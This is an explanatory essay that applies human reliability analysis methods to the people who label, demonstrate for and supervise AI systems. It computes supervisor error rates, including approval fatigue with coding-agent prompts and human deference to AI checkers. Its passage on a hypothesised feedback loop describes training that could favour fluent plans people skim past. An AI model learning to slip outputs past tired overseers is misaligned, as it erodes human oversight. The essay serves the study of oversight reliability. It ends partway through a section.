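# Applying human reliability analysis to people who supervise and label AI

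## What human reliability analysis is, and whom it would study in AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how reliably people perform a defined task. It began at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, where analysts wanted to predict how often workers would make mistakes when assembling nuclear weapons. The nuclear power industry then adopted it to estimate the risk of a core-melt accident, as Patriarca, Ramos and colleagues recount in *Human reliability analysis* (2020), a review of the field. Human errors also matter in artificial intelligence, where some people label the data a system learns from, some show it how to do a task, and some watch it work and can stop it.

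A programmer might use a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Before each command, the agent displays a prompt, and the programmer approves or refuses. Forty prompts into the afternoon, the programmer might approve a command that would delete files nobody has backed up. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, staged a similar situation for 1,053 paid testers, and 910 of them approved the dangerous command. An analyst would want to know how often people do this in ordinary work and what makes it more likely. A developer would also worry about what the agent's next version will learn from this approval if it trains on records of what people approved.

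HRA has well-developed methods for estimating how often people make errors. It does not address what a system learns from those errors, because equipment such as a valve does not change its behaviour after an operator turns it the wrong way.

### How an analysis proceeds

The basic quantity is the human error probability. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define it for cases where counts exist:

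human error probability = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

Each of Anthropic's testers had one opportunity to approve the dangerous command, so the probability of approving it was 910/1,053, or about 0.86. The denominator has to be chosen carefully, because dividing the 910 approvals by all the prompts the testers saw, nearly all of them ordinary, would give a reassuringly low figure that means very little.

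Swain and Guttmann define an error, without implying blame, as any action outside the limits that the system can tolerate. They expected most errors in a well-defined workplace to come from the situation, such as a badly written procedure or two neighbouring controls with similar labels, and relatively few from the character of the worker. They were therefore interested in performance shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower the probability of error. Their list includes work hours, staffing, the labelling of displays, stress, skill, repetitiveness and feedback. Someone who approves an agent's commands faces several harmful factors at once, because the prompts are repetitive, they interrupt other work, and a wrong approval may bring no feedback. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for the state in which users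 stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A typical analysis starts by describing the system, the people and their working conditions, and then breaks the job into steps. For a programmer approving a command, the steps might be noticing the prompt, reading the command, working out what it would do on this particular machine, comparing that with what the user asked for, and pressing the key. Next the analyst lists what could go wrong at each step. The programmer might read only the first half of a long command, or read all of it and mistake the live database for a test copy. The analyst then estimates how likely each error is, using recorded error counts if they exist and otherwise similar tasks or expert judgement. The standard methods differ mainly in how they factor working conditions into that estimate.

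The analyst then asks whether a later check would catch the error before it did harm. Swain and Guttmann call an error caught in time a recovered error. A second reviewer or an automatic filter, for example, can recover a wrong approval. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI checker catches 60%, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. That figure is right only if the AI does as well on the hazards the person missed as on the others. If both tend to miss the hard cases, one checker's failure on an item makes the other's more likely, which analysts call dependence. The joint miss rate could then be as high as 20%, in which case the AI misses everything the person misses and the second check adds nothing.

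The last steps are to assess the consequences of uncaught errors, propose changes to the system, and analyze the changed system. Swain and Guttmann made modest claims for their probabilities, which they thought adequate for comparing designs and procedures within a plant and for rough comparisons among plants.

### Two ways of sorting errors

Alan Swain divided errors by what the person visibly did. An error of omission is failing to do something the task required, and an error of commission is doing something wrong. A supervisor who never opens the agent's log makes the first kind, and one who clicks "approve" on the deletion makes the second. Which kind an inattentive supervisor makes can depend on the software. If the agent waits for permission, the supervisor wrongly approves the action. If the agent goes ahead unless someone objects, the supervisor fails to object, and there is no record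 of a human decision.

Swain and Guttmann also list other errors of commission: extra acts that nobody required, acts done out of order and acts done at the wrong time. They considered the extra acts the weak point of the whole method, because no analyst can anticipate all of them and their probabilities are very uncertain. In AI, an example of an extra act would be a supervisor becoming alarmed by an agent that is working properly and stopping it halfway through moving a database.

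The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason sorted errors by what went wrong in the person's thinking. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates such a scheme with industrial cases.

| Type | What goes wrong | Case in HSE's guidance | An equivalent in AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person knows what to do, but the action comes out wrong | A chemist transposed figures in a calculation, and the resulting explosion destroyed the plant | An annotator prefers answer A and clicks B |
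| Lapse | The person forgets a step or loses the place | A tanker driver answered a telephone, then drove off with the hose still connected | A reviewer returns from a break and forgets that half of the agent's changes are still unread |
| Mistake | The person does the wrong thing and believes it right | An operator ignored high-level alarms, unaware that a wider pipe was filling the tank faster than usual | A developer assumes that code is correct because it passes its tests |
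| Violation | The person knowingly departs from a rule | A worker in a noisy workplace leaves off the ear defenders | An annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer although the project forbids it |

Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who habitually made the mistake in the last column, trusting passing tests, and who also took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Asking such a developer to look again does little good, because they will apply the same rule. Slips respond better to a second look or a better layout of buttons. Violations need a different remedy. HSE attributes most of them to a wish to get the job done, so people will keep committing them if they have a quota that nobody can meet honestly.

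The distinction also matters for training. An annotator whose finger occasionally slips may mislabel items scattered across the dataset, but one who wrongly believes that two medicines are safe to take together will mislabel every item that mentions the pair, a pattern that a model can learn. Slips can also form patterns, for instance when a tired annotator starts to favour whichever answer appears on the left.

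HSE's definition of an error requires that it led to an undesirable outcome. In the nuclear handbook, Swain and Guttmann instead warn against equating an error with its consequences. They give the example of coffee that spills on the floor of a control room when it could as easily have spilled on the control panel. Their definition is more useful for AI. Nothing dangerous ran in Anthropic's experiment, but if the wrong approvals had gone into a training set, they would have looked exactly like right ones.

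### Annotators, demonstrators and intervening supervisors

An annotator labels data, or rates and compares the outputs of an AI. Developers may train the model directly on the labels, as answers it should reproduce. They usually use comparisons to train a reward model, which scores the AI's behaviour. They then adjust the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, so that it earns higher scores. The reward model extends an annotator's error in a comparison to cases that no annotator saw.

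A demonstrator supplies the behaviour itself, by driving the car, guiding the robot arm or writing out a model answer. Training then makes the policy more likely to do what the demonstrator did in a similar situation. The demonstration is the target whether or not anyone has judged its quality, so a policy trained on a driver who brakes late learns to brake late. Omissions also cause problems, because if no demonstrator ever had to recover from a skid, the data contain no example of how to do it.

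An intervening supervisor watches an AI act and can approve, block or take over. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, concentrates on one part of this work, locating and identifying errors. This is hard because an error's symptom can appear long after the error itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of AI agent teams. The original fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from fault to visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, so a supervisor who read only the final output would have missed a chance to catch the error earlier.

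The supervisor's immediate purpose is to prevent harm, but each decision can also become a training label. An approval can count as a success and a block as a failure. A takeover provides more information because it records both the situation and what the supervisor did in it, like a short demonstration. Inaction can also become data. If a developer treats the absence of an objection as consent, a supervisor who was looking elsewhere has in effect labelled the agent's behaviour as good.

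Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop, though they do not measure it. In the loop, tired people approve plans that read fluently, and developers treat the approvals as evidence of success. Training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which people are even less likely to scrutinise.

Many deployed agents are not trained on their supervisors' decisions. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models without training them further. One team that handles medical records had a contract preventing the model's provider from training on its data. In a deployment like that, a wrong approval may still cause immediate harm, but the model does not learn from it.

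### Error and disagreement

An analyst needs a standard to count errors against. A reactor operator has a procedure and a set of tolerances, but an annotator who must say whether a joke is offensive has neither, and two careful annotators may answer differently.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing to separate the cases. Suppose first that every item has one true label. The label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is then

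Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true label and the other terms are sources of error. The term βⱼ belongs to the item, which may be blurred or ambiguous. (In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which of them talks?) The term ρᵢ belongs to the annotator: someone without medical knowledge may get a claim about vitamin D wrong every time. The term σᵢⱼₜ belongs to the occasion, as when a tired annotator gets a fact about Venus wrong after getting it right earlier. In a dataset where several people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three.

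They then drop the assumption that each item has a single true label. For hate speech or sentiment, the true label may differ between annotators, and part of what looked like ρᵢ is legitimate disagreement. An annotator can still err by misreading the text or clicking the wrong box, but an error is now a label that departs from that annotator's own considered judgement. Chew and colleagues offer a test of which assumption better fits a given dataset.

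A measure of agreement cannot show by itself which labels are errors. Pan and colleagues had three people sort AI agents by field of application, a fairly dry task, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.636, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. We can't tell from this figure how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from agents that fit two categories equally well. If an item misleads everyone, they can also agree perfectly on a wrong label. An analyst who counts every departure from the majority as an error will therefore overstate the error probability on contested items and miss shared errors on misleading ones.

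Approvals can be hard to judge for the same reason. Almost anyone would want to stop a command that wipes a company's live database. But one user may want a folder of old drafts deleted when another would consider it a serious loss, so an analyst has to establish what the particular user wanted before calling the approval an error.

### Effective oversight, and how much depends on it

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. They use "intervention" for anything from correcting a single output to retraining the system. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

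A human error probability measures only part of what makes an overseer effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions: the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. A supervisor with a broken stop button could spot every bad action and still prevent none of them. The paper ties these conditions to moral responsibility, while Swain and Guttmann refuse to assign blame. The two views still overlap, because the paper's own example of lost self-control is caused by the situation. A person oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Human reliability analysis would call that dullness a performance shaping factor.

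Supervisors can also err by passing bad behaviour (wrongful acceptance) or refusing good behaviour (wrongful rejection). Papers on the subject use "false positive" for both, so these plainer names are less likely to confuse. A supervisor who blocks everything never commits a wrongful acceptance but is useless, so an analysis has to count both kinds of error.

Much still depends on these people. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their deployed agents relied on human checking. Of the 60 who reported how long their agents run unattended, 68% allowed at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues caution against treating such figures as fixed rates, and practice has since changed. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic classifier, rather than the user, decide by default whether to allow individual commands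 in Claude Code for most of its subscribers. The software returns to manual approval when the classifier blocks the agent so often that it gets stuck, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code users will see fewer prompts than before, but a larger share of those prompts will be difficult.

Few studies apply HRA directly to any of the three jobs. Patriarca and colleagues found 2,140 documents on human reliability published up to April 2019, but they define the field by systems in which people monitor and control. That definition covers a supervisor who intervenes, but it does not obviously cover annotators and demonstrators, who may finish their work months before the AI acts. In related work, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) cites an error assessment for autonomous cargo ships that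 focuses on collaboration between people and the ship's automation. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* treats safety as the joint reliability of a person and an AI, and illustrates this with assumed detection rates.

Borrowing error rates from older industries would be a quick but poor way to fill the gap. HSE lists as a common failing that companies use precise probabilities of human failure, usually very low ones, without recording the assumptions or data behind them. The same criticism would apply to using an error rate from a valve-checking task for a person who compares chatbot answers, unless someone had first shown that the two tasks make similar demands.

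## How the standard methods would calculate a supervisor's error rate

The standard methods start from a base rate, the error probability for a broad kind of task, and adjust it for a particular person's working conditions. The base rates come from published tables, most of them written for nuclear plants. Those tables have no row for rating a chatbot's answers or approving an AI agent's commands, so the analyst has to choose the closest one.

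THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, deals in detail with one person checking another, so it suits an annotator whose labels go to a reviewer. SPAR-H, a shorter American method built around a worksheet, can handle a demonstrator working with awkward equipment. HEART, which is popular in Britain, has a category for quick routine tasks and fits a supervisor who approves an agent's commands.

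The inputs that describe AI work in these calculations are illustrative. A 5% miss rate, for example, is a round number, not a measurement. The base rates and multipliers come from the methods themselves.

### An annotator and a reviewer, by THERP

An analyst using THERP draws an event tree, a diagram that forks at each step of a task into success and failure. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the chance of reaching its end, then adds the results for the paths that end in failure to get the chance that the whole task fails. Swain and Guttmann supplied tables of error probabilities for individual steps, drawing on plant data and expert judgement. Many entries concern small physical tasks. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists several with a probability of 0.001, including picking the wrong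 display from a group that look alike and misreading a digital indicator.

Suppose an annotator labels 10,000 items and gets 5% of them wrong. At the first fork, 9,500 items go down the correct branch and 500 go down the wrong one. A reviewer then checks every label, so the wrong branch forks again into errors the reviewer catches and errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer misses 5% of the wrong labels, 25 remain. The joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

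The correct branch needs a second fork too, because a reviewer can change a right label to a wrong one. If the reviewer changes 1% of the 9,500 correct labels, this adds 95 new errors, nearly four times as many as the reviewer let through. An analyst who treats review only as a chance to recover errors will leave out these new ones.

The 0.25% figure also assumes no dependence between the two people. THERP lets the analyst choose among five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas. In the table below, *p* is the reviewer's ordinary miss rate, here 5%.

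| Dependence | Reviewer's chance of missing an error the annotator made | With *p* = 5% | Joint miss rate | Wrong labels left in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 5% | 0.25% | 25 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) ÷ 20 | 9.75% | 0.49% | 49 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7 | 18.6% | 0.93% | 93 |
| High | (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 | 52.5% | 2.6% | 263 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% | 500 |

All five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, where *a* is the degree of dependence: 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. One reading is that the reviewer is bound to repeat the annotator's failure in a share *a* of cases and misses errors at the ordinary rate *p* in the rest. Even low dependence nearly doubles the number of errors the reviewer misses. At high dependence, halving the reviewer's ordinary miss rate to 2.5% would cut the missed errors only from 263 to 256.

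Analysts have used these percentages for more than four decades, although Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available. Yang and Park have made a start. They rearranged the formula so that they could estimate *a* from counts of failures:

*a* = (*m* − *wp*) ÷ *w*(1 − *p*)

Here *w* is the number of people who failed at the earlier action, *m* is the number who failed at both actions, and *p* is the error probability for the later action alone. Yang and Park applied this to students starting up a simulated reactor. The eight pairs of actions they present gave values from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's low and moderate levels.

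The data are limited, however. Each pair had 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures, and one of the 100% figures comes from a single student who failed at two consecutive steps. Every pair shown includes at least one joint failure, which favours high estimates. Yang and Park also had to take their value of *p*, 0.001, from SPAR-H, because they assumed that earlier actions had influenced every action in their data.

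A labelling project could collect much better counts with seeded tests, which are cases with a known correct answer that it places unannounced in normal work. Suppose annotators get 50 seeded items wrong and reviewers miss 20 of those errors. Suppose reviewers also miss 5% of the wrong labels that the project itself planted on randomly chosen items. At that rate, they would miss 2.5 of 50 errors, so *a* = (20 − 2.5) ÷ (50 − 2.5), or about 37%, which lies between moderate and high dependence.

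### Why people who never meet can fail together

Without such counts, the analyst has to judge the level of dependence. Training material from the NRC, America's nuclear regulator, contains SPAR-H worksheets with a table for this. The analyst notes whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time and place, and whether any new cues appear in between. The analyst then assigns complete dependence if one crew acts twice in quick succession in the same place, and low dependence if different crews act at different times in different places. Two annotators in different cities who label the same item a week apart would therefore have low dependence.

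This could be badly wrong, because annotators who work in different places can still share a misunderstanding. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) traces dependence between larger tasks to a mistaken mindset that persists from one task to the next. It quotes a criterion that actions are likely to fail together if they stem from the same set of indications or if one procedure links them. Two annotators who read the same misleading item under the same guidelines meet both conditions.

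A medical case in the NRC's course material shows how a check can fail in this way. In November 1991, a physicist preparing a patient's radiation treatment picked up another patient's chart and programmed the machine from it. The physicist and a resident physician then carefully compared the machine's printout with the same wrong chart, and the two matched. They found the error only after treatment began, when an observer happened to ask how long it would last and they gave different answers. Similarly, a second annotator could miss a labelling error caused by a mistake in the guidelines that both annotators use.

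Having more people present does not necessarily prevent an error. In a 1992 case from the same material, three technologists and a physician all knew that a radiation alarm was flashing after a patient's treatment. They believed the monitor was faulty, reset it and sent the patient back to her nursing home with the radioactive source still in her body. None of them used the portable meter, which would have shown whether the alarm was correct.

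Hard items make annotators' errors dependent even when the guidelines are sound. Suppose that 10% of items are hard, and that each of two annotators independently mislabels 40% of the hard items and about 1.1% of the easy ones. Each then has an overall error rate of 5%. Both will be wrong on 16% of the hard items and almost none of the easy ones, which comes to 1.6% of all items. This joint error rate is more than six times the 0.25% that an analyst would get by multiplying the overall rates, although neither annotator has influenced the other. It corresponds to a value for *a* of about 29%.

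The discrepancy grows with more reviewers. If an annotator and three reviewers each miss 5% independently, the joint miss rate is about 6 in a million. For a series of checkers, the SPAR-H worksheets require at least moderate dependence for the third error in the sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth. Assuming low dependence for the first reviewer and these minimums for the other two, the joint rate is about 475 in a million, or about 76 times higher. Whaley and colleagues restrict this rule to checkers who stand over an operator's shoulder, where personal trust matters, so for AI work it fits best when reviewers can see who labelled an item and how. They also mention a good-practice guide that recommends a minimum joint probability of 10 in a million, mainly to make analysts think about dependence.

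In a newer NRC model, the analyst puts less weight on what two actions have in common, such as personnel or location, and instead works out how the failure of one action changes the circumstances of the next. This fits labelling better, because an annotator who writes a fluent justification for a wrong label changes what the reviewer reads. A project can prevent that by hiding the label and justification until the reviewer has answered.

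### Multiplying a person's misses by an AI's

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* proposes judging a person and an AI checker together, and the same formulas can test that proposal. In one of its examples, the person catches 80% of laboratory hazards and the AI catches 70%, so their joint miss rate is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%.

The paper's reason for multiplying is that people and AI systems fail differently. A language model does not tire or become complacent after months of uneventful work. This is plausible for some hazards, and people and AI systems could even tend to err on different cases, which would put the true figure below 6%. The paper also warns that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to a wrong AI output, but it does not measure how often that happens, and its table has no row for it.

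| Assumption | Calculation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.20 × 0.30 | 6% |
| The AI checks after the person, with high dependence | 0.20 × 0.65 | 13% |
| The person checks after the AI, with high dependence | 0.30 × 0.60 | 18% |
| The person accepts whatever the AI reports | 0.30 × 1 | 30% |

The order matters because THERP's formulas apply to whoever acts later. If the AI goes second and the person ignores it while working, the pair cannot miss more than the 20% that the person misses alone. If the person reads the AI's report before looking, the pair can miss more than that. Someone who trusts the report completely will miss everything the AI misses, and the laboratory will be less safe than it was without the AI.

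The proposal holds up better in its night-shift example, where a tired person catches only half the hazards. If the person and the AI make errors independently, together they miss 15% of hazards. If the person defers completely to the AI, they miss 30%, still well below the 50% that the person would miss alone. The case for adding an AI checker is therefore strongest when the person misses many hazards, and it is most sensitive to dependence between their errors when the person is already good. A developer who wants to multiply the two miss rates should first measure how often the person catches the hazards that the AI misses, with the AI's report on the screen.

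### A demonstrator, by SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) replaces THERP's long tables with two kinds of task, diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting a complex situation to deciding to act, and has a base error rate of 0.01. Action covers carrying out the decision and has a base error rate of 0.001. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, such as available time, complexity and the quality of the equipment, and each rating has a multiplier.

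A demonstrator might guide a robot arm remotely to show it how to load a dishwasher. The controls lag behind the demonstrator's hand, so the analyst rates the equipment "poor" (×10). The written instructions are ambiguous about where the glasses go, so the analyst rates them "available, but poor" (×5). The task is moderately complex (×2). The combined multiplier is 10 × 5 × 2 = 100, which would raise the action error rate from 0.001 to 0.1.

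Simple multiplication can produce a probability above 1 if conditions are bad enough. When three or more factors are harmful, the worksheets therefore require a correction:

error probability = (base rate × multiplier) ÷ (base rate × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

For the demonstrator this is 0.1 ÷ 1.099, or about 0.09. The correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds of failure, rather than the probability, by 100. It makes little difference here, but with a combined multiplier of 1,000 it would give a 0.5 probability of failure instead of certain failure.

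A rate of 0.09 has to refer to a defined opportunity for error. If it applies to each dish placed and a demonstration contains 20 placements, about 85% of demonstrations will include at least one error, assuming that errors are independent. If it applies to the whole demonstration, 9% will. The analyst must establish which applies before anyone uses the rate to decide how many demonstrations to discard.

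The base rate is the more serious problem. Whaley and colleagues explain that 0.001 covers only simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and that an analyst should normally include diagnosis and must justify leaving it out. A person loading a dishwasher by remote control is constantly deciding what to pick up and how to hold it. The next table adds the chance of a diagnosis error, counting a case where both the diagnosis and the action fail as one error.

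| Assumed conditions for diagnosis | Diagnosis error | Action error | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis left out | – | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Normal conditions | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ambiguous instructions and moderate complexity (×10) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a poor camera view (×100) | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.55 even though the demonstrator's hand movements don't change. Each row is defensible, but the last two need care. Whaley and colleagues caution analysts against counting one influence twice under different headings. Lagging controls are a reason to raise the action rate. Only a blurred picture, which is a reason to raise the diagnosis rate, would justify the bottom row.

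Boring and Blackman traced where SPAR-H's numbers came from. Its error rate for diagnosis is THERP's median for diagnosing a problem in a control room within 30 minutes. Its error rate for actions comes from a 1975 reactor safety study's estimate for operating a switch by mistake, along with similar entries in THERP. The method's developers matched multipliers to THERP where they could and otherwise used expert judgement. Similar answers from SPAR-H and THERP are therefore not independent confirmation of each other.

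Some of the multipliers have also changed a lot. In the 1995 version, poor equipment had a multiplier of 5 in an old plant, 3 in a refitted one and 2 in a new one. The later worksheets use 10 for all three. Using 2 instead of 10 for the robot's controls would reduce the estimated action error from 0.09 to about 0.02. The multiplier for having no procedure was 10 in 1995 and is 50 in the later worksheets, although the THERP entry that Boring and Blackman cite for it implies only a doubling.

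Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not act separately or combine by multiplication. A demonstrator's error rate would also be the same for nine different fumbles as for one wrong grip repeated nine times, although a policy is more likely to learn the repeated grip.

### An intervening supervisor, by HEART

J. C. Williams introduced HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in the mid-1980s. The analyst picks one of a short list of generic tasks, each with a base rate, and then looks for error-producing conditions. Every condition has a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies and calculates:

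effect = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

A supervisor who approves an agent's commands all afternoon might fit the category for a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill, which has a base error rate of 0.02. Three conditions seem relevant: the supervisor probably underestimates the danger because the earlier commands were harmless, approvals get little or no independent checking, and the work is highly repetitive.

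| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Effect at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged risk | ×4 | ×2.5 |
| Little or no independent checking | ×3 | ×2 |
| Repetitive work | ×1.1 | ×1.05 |
| **Combined** | **×13.2** | **×5.25** |
| **Error probability, from a base rate of 0.02** | **0.26** | **0.11** |

The answer therefore changes by a factor of 2.5 depending on how strongly the analyst thinks the conditions apply. The choice of category can change it far more. HEART's category for a totally unfamiliar task, performed at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences, has a base rate of 0.55, which is more than 27 times the rate for a routine task. Both categories can accurately describe this supervisor's work, because pressing "approve" is routine but the command on the screen may be one that they have never seen and do not understand.

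Applying the same three conditions at half strength to a base rate of 0.55 gives 2.9, which is too high to be a probability. HEART's basic formula has no correction like SPAR-H's, so the analyst would have to cap the answer at 1 and conclude that the supervisor always fails. Another analyst might argue that a supervisor with a written checklist belongs in the category for changing a system's state by following procedures with some checking. That category's base rate is 0.003, which the same conditions at half strength raise to 0.016. Three analysts could therefore estimate the same person's error rate at 2%, 11% and 100%, all with correct arithmetic.

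A more detailed description of the job would help here. Most commands an agent proposes are familiar, but a few are not. If the supervisor approves both kinds equally quickly, the analyst should estimate a separate error rate for each. The rate for unfamiliar commands matters more for safety.

If enough conditions apply, they can affect the error rate more than the task category does. In a common teaching example, an inexperienced plant operator has to isolate a bypass route. The base rate is 0.003, but five conditions, including low morale and conflicting objectives, multiply it by about 90, to 0.27. The calculation treats the conditions as independent. That is doubtful for the supervisor, because a long run of harmless commands makes the work repetitive and also leads the supervisor to underrate the risk.

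The multipliers are hard to check because the data behind them have never been fully published. They can also differ sharply from those in other methods. HEART's multiplier for the first half hour of repetitive work is at most 1.1. Whaley and colleagues treat prolonged monitoring as a fitness-for-duty issue, noting that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes, and SPAR-H's multiplier for "degraded fitness" is 5. The analyst also has to avoid counting a missing check twice, because HEART raises the supervisor's own error rate when there is no checker, while THERP includes a checker as a separate branch of the tree.

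### Splitting the supervisor's task, by IDHEAS-ECA

One HEART category has to cover everything the supervisor does between seeing a prompt and pressing a key. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer NRC method that divides the task further, into five cognitive functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams.

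For the supervisor, detection means noticing that a command contains a deletion. Understanding means realising that the folder holds the only copy of the data, decision-making means concluding that the command should not run, and carrying out the action means pressing "block". Coordination would matter if the supervisor had to ask another team whether they still needed the folder.

Suppose the failure probabilities are 0.02 for detection, 0.10 for understanding, 0.03 for the decision and 0.001 for the key press, with no other team involved. If any one of these failures is enough to let the command through, the overall probability is

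1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.999) ≈ 0.15

A larger "block" button could reduce this error rate by at most 0.001, while showing the supervisor that no backup exists could reduce it by up to two-thirds. HEART produces a similar figure, 0.11, but a designer can learn much less from it about what to change.

IDHEAS-ECA also separates errors of thought from a shortage of time. The analyst estimates how much time the person needs and how much is available, with a spread for each, and calculates the chance that the person will need more time than is available. Suppose an agent waits ten seconds for an objection and then proceeds. If supervisors need eight seconds on average, with a standard deviation of three seconds and a roughly normal distribution, about 25% of them will be too late. Combining this with the 0.15 for errors of thought gives about 0.36. Extra training in what commands do would help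 the supervisors who ran out of time only if it also made them faster.

SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA also combine the effects of working conditions differently. SPAR-H multiplies them, so multipliers of 10, 5 and 2 give 100. IDHEAS-ECA adds the increases above 1, so the same three numbers would give 1 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 15. The weights in the two methods are not interchangeable, but the example shows how much the final estimate can depend on a choice of formula that its users may never notice. The NRC paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA accounts for these conditions.

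The method's numbers draw on a wider range of evidence than those in the older methods. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a companion work by the same three authors, says many conventional methods lacked a strong data basis, which sometimes left uncertainties large enough to affect regulators' decisions. It gathers results from nuclear operations and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement into 27 tables, with separate tables for interruptions and multitasking, mental fatigue, and how one action depends on another. A table on interruptions is more obviously relevant than a table on valves to someone who approves prompts between other tasks.

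### A precedent in maintenance records

One earlier application of human reliability analysis covers a task similar to annotation. Factory technicians who repair a machine record what went wrong by choosing from a fixed list of categories, and engineers hope to train AI systems on those records. *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders* (Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage, 2019) analysed this task and counted a record as an error when nobody could use its data for later analysis. A common example was choosing "miscellaneous" and typing an explanation by hand.

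They began by breaking the task into steps. The technician recalls the symptoms, works out how they are connected and decides what kind of problem it was. If the problem was not routine, the technician has to put this understanding into the database's terms and search the menus until a category fits or time runs out. Annotators do something similar when they have to fit a chatbot's odd answer into a list of policy violations.

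Sexton and colleagues identified nine possible errors along this path and twelve performance shaping factors. Several of the factors closely resemble ones in labelling work, such as the delay between seeing a problem and reporting it, the design of the interface, and communication between managers and the shop floor. They then matched each error to a failure type in CREAM, another human reliability method, whose base rates came from expert judgement. They classed not knowing how the machine works as a "faulty diagnosis", with a base rate of 0.2, and giving up the search for a category as an "observation not made", with a base rate of 0.003.

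Borrowing an error rate because its description sounds similar can be misleading. For example, a technician who does not know the classification scheme may choose the wrong code. Sexton and colleagues classify this as an error of knowledge, but they match it to "action on wrong object", which has a base rate of 0.0005. That rate would be reasonable for pressing the wrong switch, but it is hard to believe for someone who does not know what the categories mean. It is also 400 times lower than the rate for a faulty diagnosis. The same match would make an annotator with a poor grasp of the guidelines look almost perfectly reliable.

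One person's errors at different steps can also depend on each other, which matters when combining the steps. Sexton and colleagues did not calculate a total. If an analyst took the highest base rate at each of the six steps and treated the steps as independent, the chance of at least one error would be about 51%, before any adjustment for working conditions. But two of those steps involve the same gap in the technician's knowledge of the machine. If the analyst counted that gap once and used the next most likely error for the other step, the total would fall to about 39%.

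Sexton and colleagues used the base rates only to decide which errors to tackle first. They recommended giving technicians reference material on how each machine works, pairing new staff with experienced colleagues, and asking for detailed categories only where the analysis needs them. To calculate final probabilities, they would have needed weights for all twelve factors. They expected to estimate three from a factory's own work orders and three more from surveys of its technicians and managers.

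## How a supervisor's errors pass into a learned policy in theory

How badly a policy behaves after training on a supervisor's decisions depends mainly on whether the supervisor's errors are random or follow some property of the behaviour being judged, and on whether the policy can learn to produce that property. The error rate alone does not show this, because in theory a policy can learn good behaviour from an annotator who gets 40% of comparisons wrong and bad behaviour from one who gets 12% wrong.

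### Accepting and rejecting

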